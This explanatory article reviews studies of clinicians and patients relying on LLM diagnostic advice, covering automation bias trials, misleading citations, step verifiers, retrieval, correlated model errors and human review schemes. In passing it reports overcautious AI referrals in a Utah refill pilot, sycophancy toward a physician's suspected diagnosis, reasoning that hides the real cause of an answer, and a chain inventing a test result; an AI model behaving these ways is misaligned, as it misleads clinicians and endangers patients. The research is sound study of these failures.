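A trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is often wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

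Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The recommendation instead suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited as evidence an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by looking for the test in the case notes.

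| | Sound advice | Planted errors | Raw loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the raw loss in reasoning score on the other three was about 23 points. The effect of reading a planted error may be larger, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

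This is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead physicians who have learned to expect it. The trial did not measure whether written reasoning makes bad advice more misleading, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses without an explanation. It also had no group without AI. As Bihorac notes, it did not measure how much the training helped, because everyone took the course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal with 72 physicians.

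### Citations that seem to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied a different kind of support for an answer, cited passages. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer chosen by an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

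The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they took a second look at the questions with CORA. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Nobody took a second look without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the question again.

How the physicians judged the citations was closely linked to whether they changed their minds. The first row of the table covers decisions where the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the second covers decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

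| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their right answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if one did. With so few cases, the margin of error around the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%, which is still far below 92%.

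The link may not be entirely causal. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own choice may have been more willing to see support in a passage. CORA's wrong answers may also have been more convincing on some questions. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign good or bad citations to the same answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

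CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that gave only the letter of its chosen option, so the physicians deferred to it without reading any chain of thought. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think their physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did establish it.

### Patients and other lay readers

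A patient has less to check an answer against and must also supply the facts. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested chatbots as medical assistants for the public in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and had almost 1,300 volunteers discuss them with a chatbot, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, none of which had reasoning training.

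In these conversations, fewer than 35% of the diagnoses and about 44% of the answers about what to do next were correct. The same models did better when the researchers entered the scenarios themselves. Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, said the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them.

The trial did not compare answers with and without written reasoning, so it can't show how the steps affect patients. It also shows a problem that better reasoning might not solve. If the woman with chest tightness never mentions that she is sweating, the model can write a sound argument for reflux from the details she gave. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* suggests that models may help clinicians more, because clinicians learn to organise a patient's information into a standard format.

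In a separate set of experiments, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one that audited chains of reasoning by changing patients' details) gave lay people and primary care physicians AI help with skin diagnoses. Some of the help included explanations written by a language model. Lack and colleagues report that with these explanations, lay people showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

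Lay readers may judge an explanation by features that have little to do with whether it is right. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers. The lay ratings collected by Afolabi and colleagues are consistent with this, since they were similar for three models that physicians rated quite differently.

### The argument that reasoning invites deference

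Lack and colleagues argue that written reasoning encourages people to defer to a model because it resembles human thought. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person changing their mind, which can lead readers to treat the model as capable of judgement. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they may accept its conclusion instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

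Lack and colleagues say that belief in the model's superior knowledge drives deference, and that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase it. In this account, resemblance to human thought is not enough by itself, since few people would let a stranger calculate their insulin dose. Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI explanations in which some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts with "the model must know something I don't".

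They also warn that success at one task can lead people to trust a model with another. A hospital might find that a model reliably recognises pneumonia on chest scans and assume that it can recognise rarer diseases too. A fluent explanation makes this mistake more likely, because a person who could explain pneumonia that well would probably know about other lung diseases.

The trials support only part of this argument. The radiologists followed wrong step-by-step explanations about as often as wrong bare diagnoses, and followed the list far more often than either. If the appearance of human thought were a major cause of deference, they should have followed the explanations more often than the bare diagnoses. The physicians who used CORA gave up right answers without reading any reasoning. Deference therefore doesn't require text that sounds like thinking, although none of these trials measured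 whether readers thought of the model as humanlike.

Other results fit the argument better. When explanations were written out in steps, the radiologists accepted correct diagnoses with faulty explanations at least as readily as those with sound ones. Experienced physicians' resistance in the dermatology experiments also fits, since they know the subject and have less reason to assume that the model's answer is better than their own.

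Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. The evidence doesn't support extending that advice to specialists, who did at least as well with step-by-step explanations as without them. The case for caution is stronger for patients, but it rests on few experiments.

### The argument that errors add up

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots accumulate rather than cancel out, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026). He disputes a common defense of AI advice, that a doctor and a model will catch each other's mistakes.

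Suppose a physician is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a model is wrong in 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about two cases, and in the other 18 the model's answer could alert the physician to the mistake. But if the model repeats half of the physician's mistakes, both will be wrong in ten cases. The physician may then become more confident in those ten answers, because the model seems to have reached them independently.

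This kind of repetition is likely when the question includes the physician's opinion. A physician who suspects reflux may describe the heavy meal in detail and leave out the sweating. Even if the physician includes everything, sycophancy can lead the model to generate arguments for the physician's diagnosis.

A randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft offers some support. In it, 70 US physicians worked through written cases, with either the physician or the AI giving the first opinion. The researchers examined 58 of the exchanges more closely. When the AI had already seen the physician's three diagnoses, its answer included all of them 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely only 3% of the time, Bihorac reports. Some of this agreement was probably correct, since a physician's list often contains the right diagnosis. The physicians' reasoning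 scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a gap that could be due to chance.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave 215 wrong answers alone and 128 with CORA, so its help removed many more errors than it introduced. This overall result contradicts the idea that errors simply add up. However, CORA did not receive the physicians' answers, so it could not repeat them. A chatbot that receives a physician's suspicion along with the case might do worse.

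Clinicians also make the mistake of ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to the usual references. Those with access scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had read its reasoning.

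### Expertise and the ability to check

Differences in expertise explain some of the conflict between the trials. When the AI was wrong, experience helped in the mammogram and dermatology experiments, but it doesn't seem to determine who benefits from an explanation when the AI is mostly right. Radiologists working on cases in their own specialty still did 13 points better with step-by-step explanations than without AI. In the 2024 image study, dermatologists' experience had no clear link to how much an explanation helped them.

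In practice, clinicians often ask AI about subjects they know less well. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined about 271 million questions that US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence, an AI service for medical information. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The share was highest in emergency medicine, which may partly reflect how specialties are defined, since emergency doctors treat problems from every field. A radiologist judging a scan in a trial is probably better able to spot a bad reasoning step than many of these clinicians.

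Even an expert needs something to check a reasoning step against. The radiologists had the scan, so they could look for the mass that the model described. A claim about what several studies together imply is much harder to check. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the work into confirming that the sources exist and contain the stated facts, deciding whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and judging whether the conclusion follows for this patient. Following a citation takes a minute or two, but judging the conclusion can require the physician to redo most of the work that the model was supposed to save.

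Readers also miss errors in ordinary medical text. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated encounters, and senior doctors might have noticed more.

### How often the AI is wrong

The model's error rate may explain even more of the conflict, because the same willingness to follow advice helps when the model is usually right and harms when it is often wrong. Ignoring a few other changes of mind, the effect of advice on accuracy is:

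Change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the model is right × how often the reader switches) − (share where only the reader is right × how often the reader gives up the right answer)

In Chanda and colleagues' study, only CORA was right in 171 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians switched to its answer in 64.3% of these, which raised their accuracy by 14.9 percentage points. Only the physician was right in 48 decisions, and they gave up their answer in 17 of these (35.4%), which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Six other answers also changed from right to wrong, so the net gain was 11.8 points.

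If the dermatology physicians had kept the same habits but used a worse model whose mistakes were unrelated to their own, then by this formula the advice would have helped only if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. The physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors had advice that was wrong in half of the cases, so one would expect a loss even if they were no more gullible than the dermatology physicians. The comparison is rough because the cases and the kinds of advice were different.

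Following CORA was also more reasonable than the 15 abandoned answers suggest. In 144 decisions, a citation seemed to support CORA and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them, so a physician who always switched to its answer would have been right 84% of the time. The physicians, deciding for themselves whether to switch, were right in 101, or 70%. They could not tell which of the seemingly supported answers were wrong.

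By the same calculation, if CORA had been right 95% of the time and the physicians had kept the same habits, their accuracy would have risen by more than 16 points. But in about one case in 80, a physician would still have switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations report separately what clinicians do when they disagree with the model and the model is wrong.

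## Can software check the reasoning before anyone acts on it?

Readers often can't tell which of a model's well-supported answers are wrong, so developers have built software to catch mistakes first. A program can redo the arithmetic, a search can find the relevant guideline, and other models can score the reasoning steps or answer the same question. All of these checks depend on the information they are given.

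### One dose, two checks

In the earlier paracetamol example, the model copied a child's weight of 22 pounds (10 kilograms) as 22 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, it therefore recommended 330 milligrams instead of 150.

A calculator check is an ordinary program that multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram and compares the result with the model's. It catches multiplication errors, but this model multiplied correctly using the wrong weight. If the program takes the weight from the model's reasoning, it also gets 22 × 15 = 330 and accepts the overdose. It needs the weight from the patient's record to get 10 × 15 = 150 and reject the model's figure.

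A step verifier is a model trained to score how likely each step is to be correct. It receives the question as well as the reasoning, so it can compare "the child weighs 22 kilograms" with the 22 pounds in the question. A good verifier might give that step 0.05 and the multiplication 0.98, and the software would reject the whole chain because of the one low score.

Now suppose the mistake happened earlier, when a nurse read 22 from a scale set to pounds and typed it into a field labelled kilograms. The record, the question and the reasoning all use 22 kilograms, so the calculator confirms 330 milligrams and the verifier detects no error. Another rule could compare the weight with the child's age, since 22 kilograms would be very unusual for a one-year-old. But if the record held another child's weight of 12 kilograms, the figure would look normal, and only weighing the child again would reveal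 the error.

### Rules that a program applies

Fixed programs work well for anything a guideline states exactly, such as a maximum daily dose, a risk score that adds points for age and diabetes, or a ban on combining two drugs. The same inputs always give the same result. EpiWorld applies this idea to epidemics by checking proposed measures against official protocols. But a program that totals a score for chest pain can't check whether the model was right to enter the pain as "typical", or catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

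Developers can also use such rules in training. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, fixed programs check each step as a model learns to assess medical studies for risk of bias, a task with written criteria. The trained model scored up to 20% higher than leading models on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 6.5% higher than a model rewarded only for its final answer.

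Most diagnoses have no ready-made program. One proposal is for a language model to extract diagnostic rules from medical text, and for a symbolic program, which follows explicit if-then rules, to apply them to each patient. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, gives an example of what such rules could look like:

- If a patient has raised pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea, infer a serious problem inside the skull.
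- If a CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, rule out bleeding as the cause.
- If the pressure is high and bleeding is ruled out, suspect a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel.

The program's record of the rules it used would show exactly how it got from the findings to the diagnosis, which a chain of thought can't guarantee. But the third rule is incomplete, because an infection or a clot in the veins that drain the brain can also raise the pressure. The program would repeat that mistake for every patient who fit the rule. A physician who noticed the mistake would have to correct it only once, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. The language model could still misread the medical text or enter the wrong findings for a patient.

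### Verifiers that score every step

Researchers call a step verifier a process reward model because developers can also use its scores as rewards in training. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a medical one with 8 billion parameters. To train it, they gave a larger language model the correct answers and relevant medical documents, and had it label each step in many reasoning chains as right or wrong.

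In use, the answering model writes up to 64 chains for one question, a search retrieves documents, and the verifier scores every step. The weakest step determines the score of the whole chain:

Score of a chain = lowest score among its steps

The software can then pick the answer from the highest-scoring chain, or add up the scores of the chains that reach each answer and pick the answer with the highest total. Suppose two chains scoring 0.30 and 0.35 conclude that a patient has reflux, and a third scoring 0.60 concludes that the patient is having a heart attack. The first method picks heart attack, and the second picks reflux, by 0.65 to 0.60.

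The second method averaged 73.5% accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for the standard Llama-3.1-8B model. Much of that gain may come from writing many chains, since a plain majority vote can also raise accuracy. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of verification, using their own verifier. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores was more accurate than a plain majority vote in all six comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Using the verifier alone to choose the best chain was less accurate than a plain majority vote in five of the six.

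Zheng and colleagues' main test measured how well verifiers find known errors. It includes one sound and one faulty chain of reasoning for each of 6,500 medical questions. Language models inserted the errors, for example by changing a number or removing a safety check, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The team's own verifier, which they had trained on errors made the same way, caught 75.7% of the faulty steps, but its success depended heavily on the kind of error.

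| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Changed number | 97.5% |
| Alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Necessary earlier step removed | 53.4% |

A verifier like this would probably detect a changed number in the paracetamol calculation. It would be more likely to miss that the chain omits a check for whether the child has already had a cold remedy containing paracetamol, because a missing step leaves no false sentence to score.

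The verifier wrongly flagged only 2.0% of the sound chains and caught the first error in 92.3% of the faulty ones. If these rates held in a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 chains were faulty, it would catch the first error in about 46 and wrongly flag about 19 sound chains. That number would be manageable to review, but real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones. The released version of Med-PRM caught more of the faulty steps (83.8%) but often raised false alarms.

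Checking the steps can reveal a problem that checking the answer would miss. One faulty chain in the benchmark contains a made-up blood test result that later steps depend on, yet it still ends in the correct diagnosis of a tumour. A physician who read that chain might believe someone had already done the test.

### A second model as critic

A hospital could skip the special training and ask another language model to look for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on this task. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, had the best overall score, 75.4 out of 100, and caught 79.0% of the faulty steps. The score gives equal weight to identifying faulty steps and identifying sound ones.

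Ranking models only by how many errors they catch would be misleading. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught 85.7% of the faulty steps, more than GPT-5.4, but it accepted only 15.9% of the sound steps in the same chains. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore warnings from a model that flags most sound steps as faulty.

### Retrieval and the quality of the evidence

Retrieval is meant to prevent errors by giving the model documents to reason from. Software divides a collection of guidelines into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then cites them in its answer. This can correct an outdated dose, but the search may find the wrong passage. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also sometimes accepted a wrong answer because a citation seemed to support it.

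In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with several other ways of making answers safer. They tested 34 open models, with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The questions described the scans in words.

In one condition, the models received only the question. In another, they also received "clean evidence", a few sentences in which a radiologist explained why the correct answer was right without giving its letter. "Conflict evidence" added one distracting sentence to that explanation but left the correct answer unchanged. The other three conditions used Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In these, the models received passages from a single search, a report compiled by a system that searched and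 reasoned in several stages, or as much retrieved text as they could take in.

The radiologist had also labelled all 865 answer options for risk before any model answered. Wind and colleagues count a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", marks options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Dangerous overconfidence means that the answer is wrong, the chosen option is high-risk or unsafe, and the model's confidence is at least 0.80. They measured confidence by how consistently the model gave the same answer, usually over 20 attempts:

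Confidence = 1 − (entropy of the repeated answers / maximum possible entropy)

On a question with four options, at least 19 of the 20 answers must agree for confidence to reach 0.80. The table gives averages over the 34 models.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
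| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-stage report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence helped by far the most, but its author knew the correct answer, so no hospital could supply such evidence for a new patient. Wind and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. One distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

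Among the realistic options, the safest choice depends on the measure. The multi-stage report gave the highest accuracy but left dangerous overconfidence at 8.0%, the same as with the question alone, because it rose in 18 models and fell in 14. The single search was less accurate but reduced dangerous overconfidence to 5.7%, or about 11 questions in 200 instead of 16. Filling the prompt with text also reduced dangerous overconfidence, but it hardly improved accuracy and raised the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds.

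Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depended more on the evidence and the way the model was used than on its size. Their figures only partly support this. The six conditions explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family (such as Qwen or Llama) explained 8%, but in two of those conditions the radiologist had in effect explained the answer. Each family also contained models of different sizes, so some of the effect of size lies in the variation that neither factor explained. Better evidence did make the choice of model matter less. With clean evidence, every family's average accuracy was between 90.4% and 97.0%.

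The risk labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, who labelled the options independently, agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time. This disagreement matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparisons between conditions, because all conditions used the same labels. The models returned only a letter, so the study tests their answers and not any written reasoning.

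### Repeated answers and groups of models

Taking a model's most common answer over several attempts removes occasional slips but not the mistakes it keeps repeating. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight of the models. Without any documents, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

Combining different models should help more if they make different mistakes. Wind and colleagues had four groups of three models vote, and on average the groups did slightly worse than their best member. On about 6% of the questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option. When the group of large models was given passages from a single search, this happened on 9.0% of the questions. That group got 13% wrong in total, so most of its mistakes were unanimous. A clinician who checked only the split votes would have missed those unanimous mistakes.

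Newer models have given a similar result. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 3,076 medical questions in September 2026. A majority vote scored 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3%. Even the best of all possible groups, which they could identify only after seeing the results, reached just 89.4%.

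### Why agreement is weak evidence

If three models were each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions. They would choose the same wrong option even less often. The rate of about 6% in the radiology study shows that the errors were related. Models learn from much of the same text, and the same misleading detail can cause errors in all of them.

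In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on general multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Some of this overlap occurs because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a weak second model with a stronger one may therefore make its mistakes less independent of the first model's.

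Critics are also less reliable when they share errors with the model they check. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Using a different kind of system may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors.

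Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a limit on what any vote can achieve:

Accuracy of the group ≤ 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

Software that picks which model should answer each question also can't get a question right if every model gets it wrong. Comparing models two at a time doesn't show how many such questions there are. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair has ten errors in common. If all three share the same ten, the software can't score above 90%. If each pair shares a different ten, at least one model is right on every question. On a mathematics test, Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that comparisons between pairs predicted, although this was only 17 problems.

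Agreement on a "wrong" answer can also mean that the official answer is wrong. The 12 models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same option. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the official answers and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. That is a good reason for clinicians to review those questions, but it doesn't prove the official answers are flawed, because Claude may share the other models' mistakes.

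Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When two models give incompatible diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and a person knows to check. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that software has no contradiction to find when models share an error that is consistent with the rest of their output.

### Sound steps and the real cause of an answer

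A verifier can show only that the stated steps are correct. In the invented case of the woman with chest tightness, her sister's opinion changed the model's answer, but the model did not list it among its reasons. A step verifier would pass those reasons, since the sweating and the diabetes are real and both support calling an ambulance. A critic would probably accept them too, and a guideline search would find a genuine citation for them. None of these checks would detect that the sister's opinion had changed the answer.

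Using a verifier to choose among 64 chains does not solve this either, because it selects the chain whose steps look most sound, whether or not those steps produced the answer.

### Tests in care and tests on benchmarks

Fixed rules have the longest record in care. Hospital prescribing software has for years checked doctors' orders against dose limits and recorded allergies, but that experience does not show how many of a language model's errors the same rules would catch. Clinicians also use services such as OpenEvidence that retrieve and cite medical literature, though wide use does not establish whether retrieval prevents harm.

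The results for repeated answers, groups of models, step verifiers and critics all come from benchmarks, as do Wind and colleagues' results for retrieval. Most of these benchmarks supply a list of possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 of their questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the drop is artificial, because a question that asks for "the true statement" can hardly be answered without the statements. But patients don't supply a list of possible answers, and software can take a vote on free-text answers only after grouping those that mean the same thing.

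## What can human review catch?

A human reviewer can do things that a software check can't, such as weighing a child again or asking a patient about other medicines. Whether reviewers catch a mistake depends on when they see the model's output, what else they can see, and how much time they have. Clinics and researchers have tried four main ways of arranging this review.

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Time it takes | Errors most likely to pass |
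|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | Each answer before anyone acts on it | Grows with every case | Errors in the facts the model collected |
| Handling flagged cases | Only the cases marked as doubtful | Small if flags are rare | Errors without a flag, and flags the reviewer ignores |
| Judging first, then seeing the AI's view | The whole case, then the AI's answer | The full time for the case, plus a comparison | Mistakes that the person and the model share |
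| Checking a sample afterwards | A selection of finished cases | Small and predictable | Rare errors, and harm done before the check |

### Approving every output

Utah has piloted the first arrangement with repeat prescriptions. An AI system from Doctronic asks patients about a medicine they already take, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. In the first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused because of the physician approval requirement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

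Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The physicians considered 31% of the cases the AI declined to renew "overly cautious" referrals.

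These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new heart medicine, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous combination. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal such an omission. Doctronic also used its own physicians as reviewers, although the state has since begun an independent review.

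The 91% agreement rate is some evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, since a physician who approved everything unread would have agreed 100% of the time. It doesn't show how many dangerous renewals they would have stopped. A clinic could measure that by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the first trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI answers.

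Reviewing every renewal is also slow. At two minutes each, 1,000 renewals take a physician about 33 hours. A clinic that shortens the review to save time may catch far fewer errors, even though a physician still signs each renewal.

### Handling only the flagged cases

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a model to check its clinicians' work and alert them to possible mistakes. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green tick means the model found nothing of concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it. The model also writes a reason for its warning and suggests what to do.

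*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who read the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for about every 14. Some of the improvement may have been in the note-taking rather than the care. When staff later phoned patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which ran the clinics, or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool.

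In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of how nearly the same tool affected patients' outcomes. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the AI group had an estimated advantage of about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The margin of error runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have made no difference.

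The two studies' findings are compatible. In the trial, too, experts rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. But about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for better decisions to improve that outcome.

In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

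Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost after the model had given a sound warning. The panel's ratings don't explain why. Some patients may have been unable to afford a recommended test. Timing may also matter, since Penda had found in earlier testing that clinicians were uncomfortable changing a plan they had already explained to the patient. This is one reason Penda chose GPT-4o, which answers quickly, while accepting that a slower reasoning model might handle difficult questions better.

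Flagging added little time or expense. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient. The panel examined only red alerts, so its ratings don't measure how many errors passed with a green tick.

### When the warning signal is wrong

In AI Consult, a model flags the clinician's possible mistakes. Qazi's group in Pakistan instead tested a signal that warns physicians about the AI's mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of those recommendations.

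Half of the recommendations a physician could receive were wrong. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light. Three models from different families each rated the recommendation, and the average of their ratings determined the light's color. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

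This is good evidence that a warning can help physicians resist bad advice. The gain is an average over all six vignettes and combines the effects of the two signals, so it can't show what happened when the light was wrong. The benchmark figure probably made the advice, which was wrong half the time, look more reliable than it was. This suggests that the traffic light produced most of the gain.

A wrong light can do harm in two ways. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and the light turns red for seven of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. A physician who checks only the red cases has 16 to look at instead of 100, but three wrong recommendations have a green light. The physician may read those three less carefully than if there were no light. A false red light could also lead the physician to abandon one of the nine sound recommendations.

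The signal probably catches planted errors more easily than real ones. The researchers planted the errors by altering ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Models often share natural errors, as in Wind and colleagues' radiology study, so the signal could well be green for a real mistake.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If two of three models rate a wrong diagnosis as 90% likely to be right and the third rates it at 30%, the average is 70%. A physician who saw the three ratings separately would notice the much lower one and could look for the reason.

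### Judging first and seeing the AI's view second

A physician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's answer first. The Stanford and Microsoft trial used a customised version of GPT-4. In both groups, the system could produce a table of the physician's and the AI's diagnoses, showing where they agreed and the evidence for and against each. The physicians could then question it.

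| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did clearly better with AI, in either order, than without it. The 75% figure for no AI comes from the physician-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. Still, an earlier trial with the same vignettes found almost no benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4, which suggests that a structured comparison helps. The physicians in the later trial were also more used to AI, so the table may not explain the whole difference between the trials.

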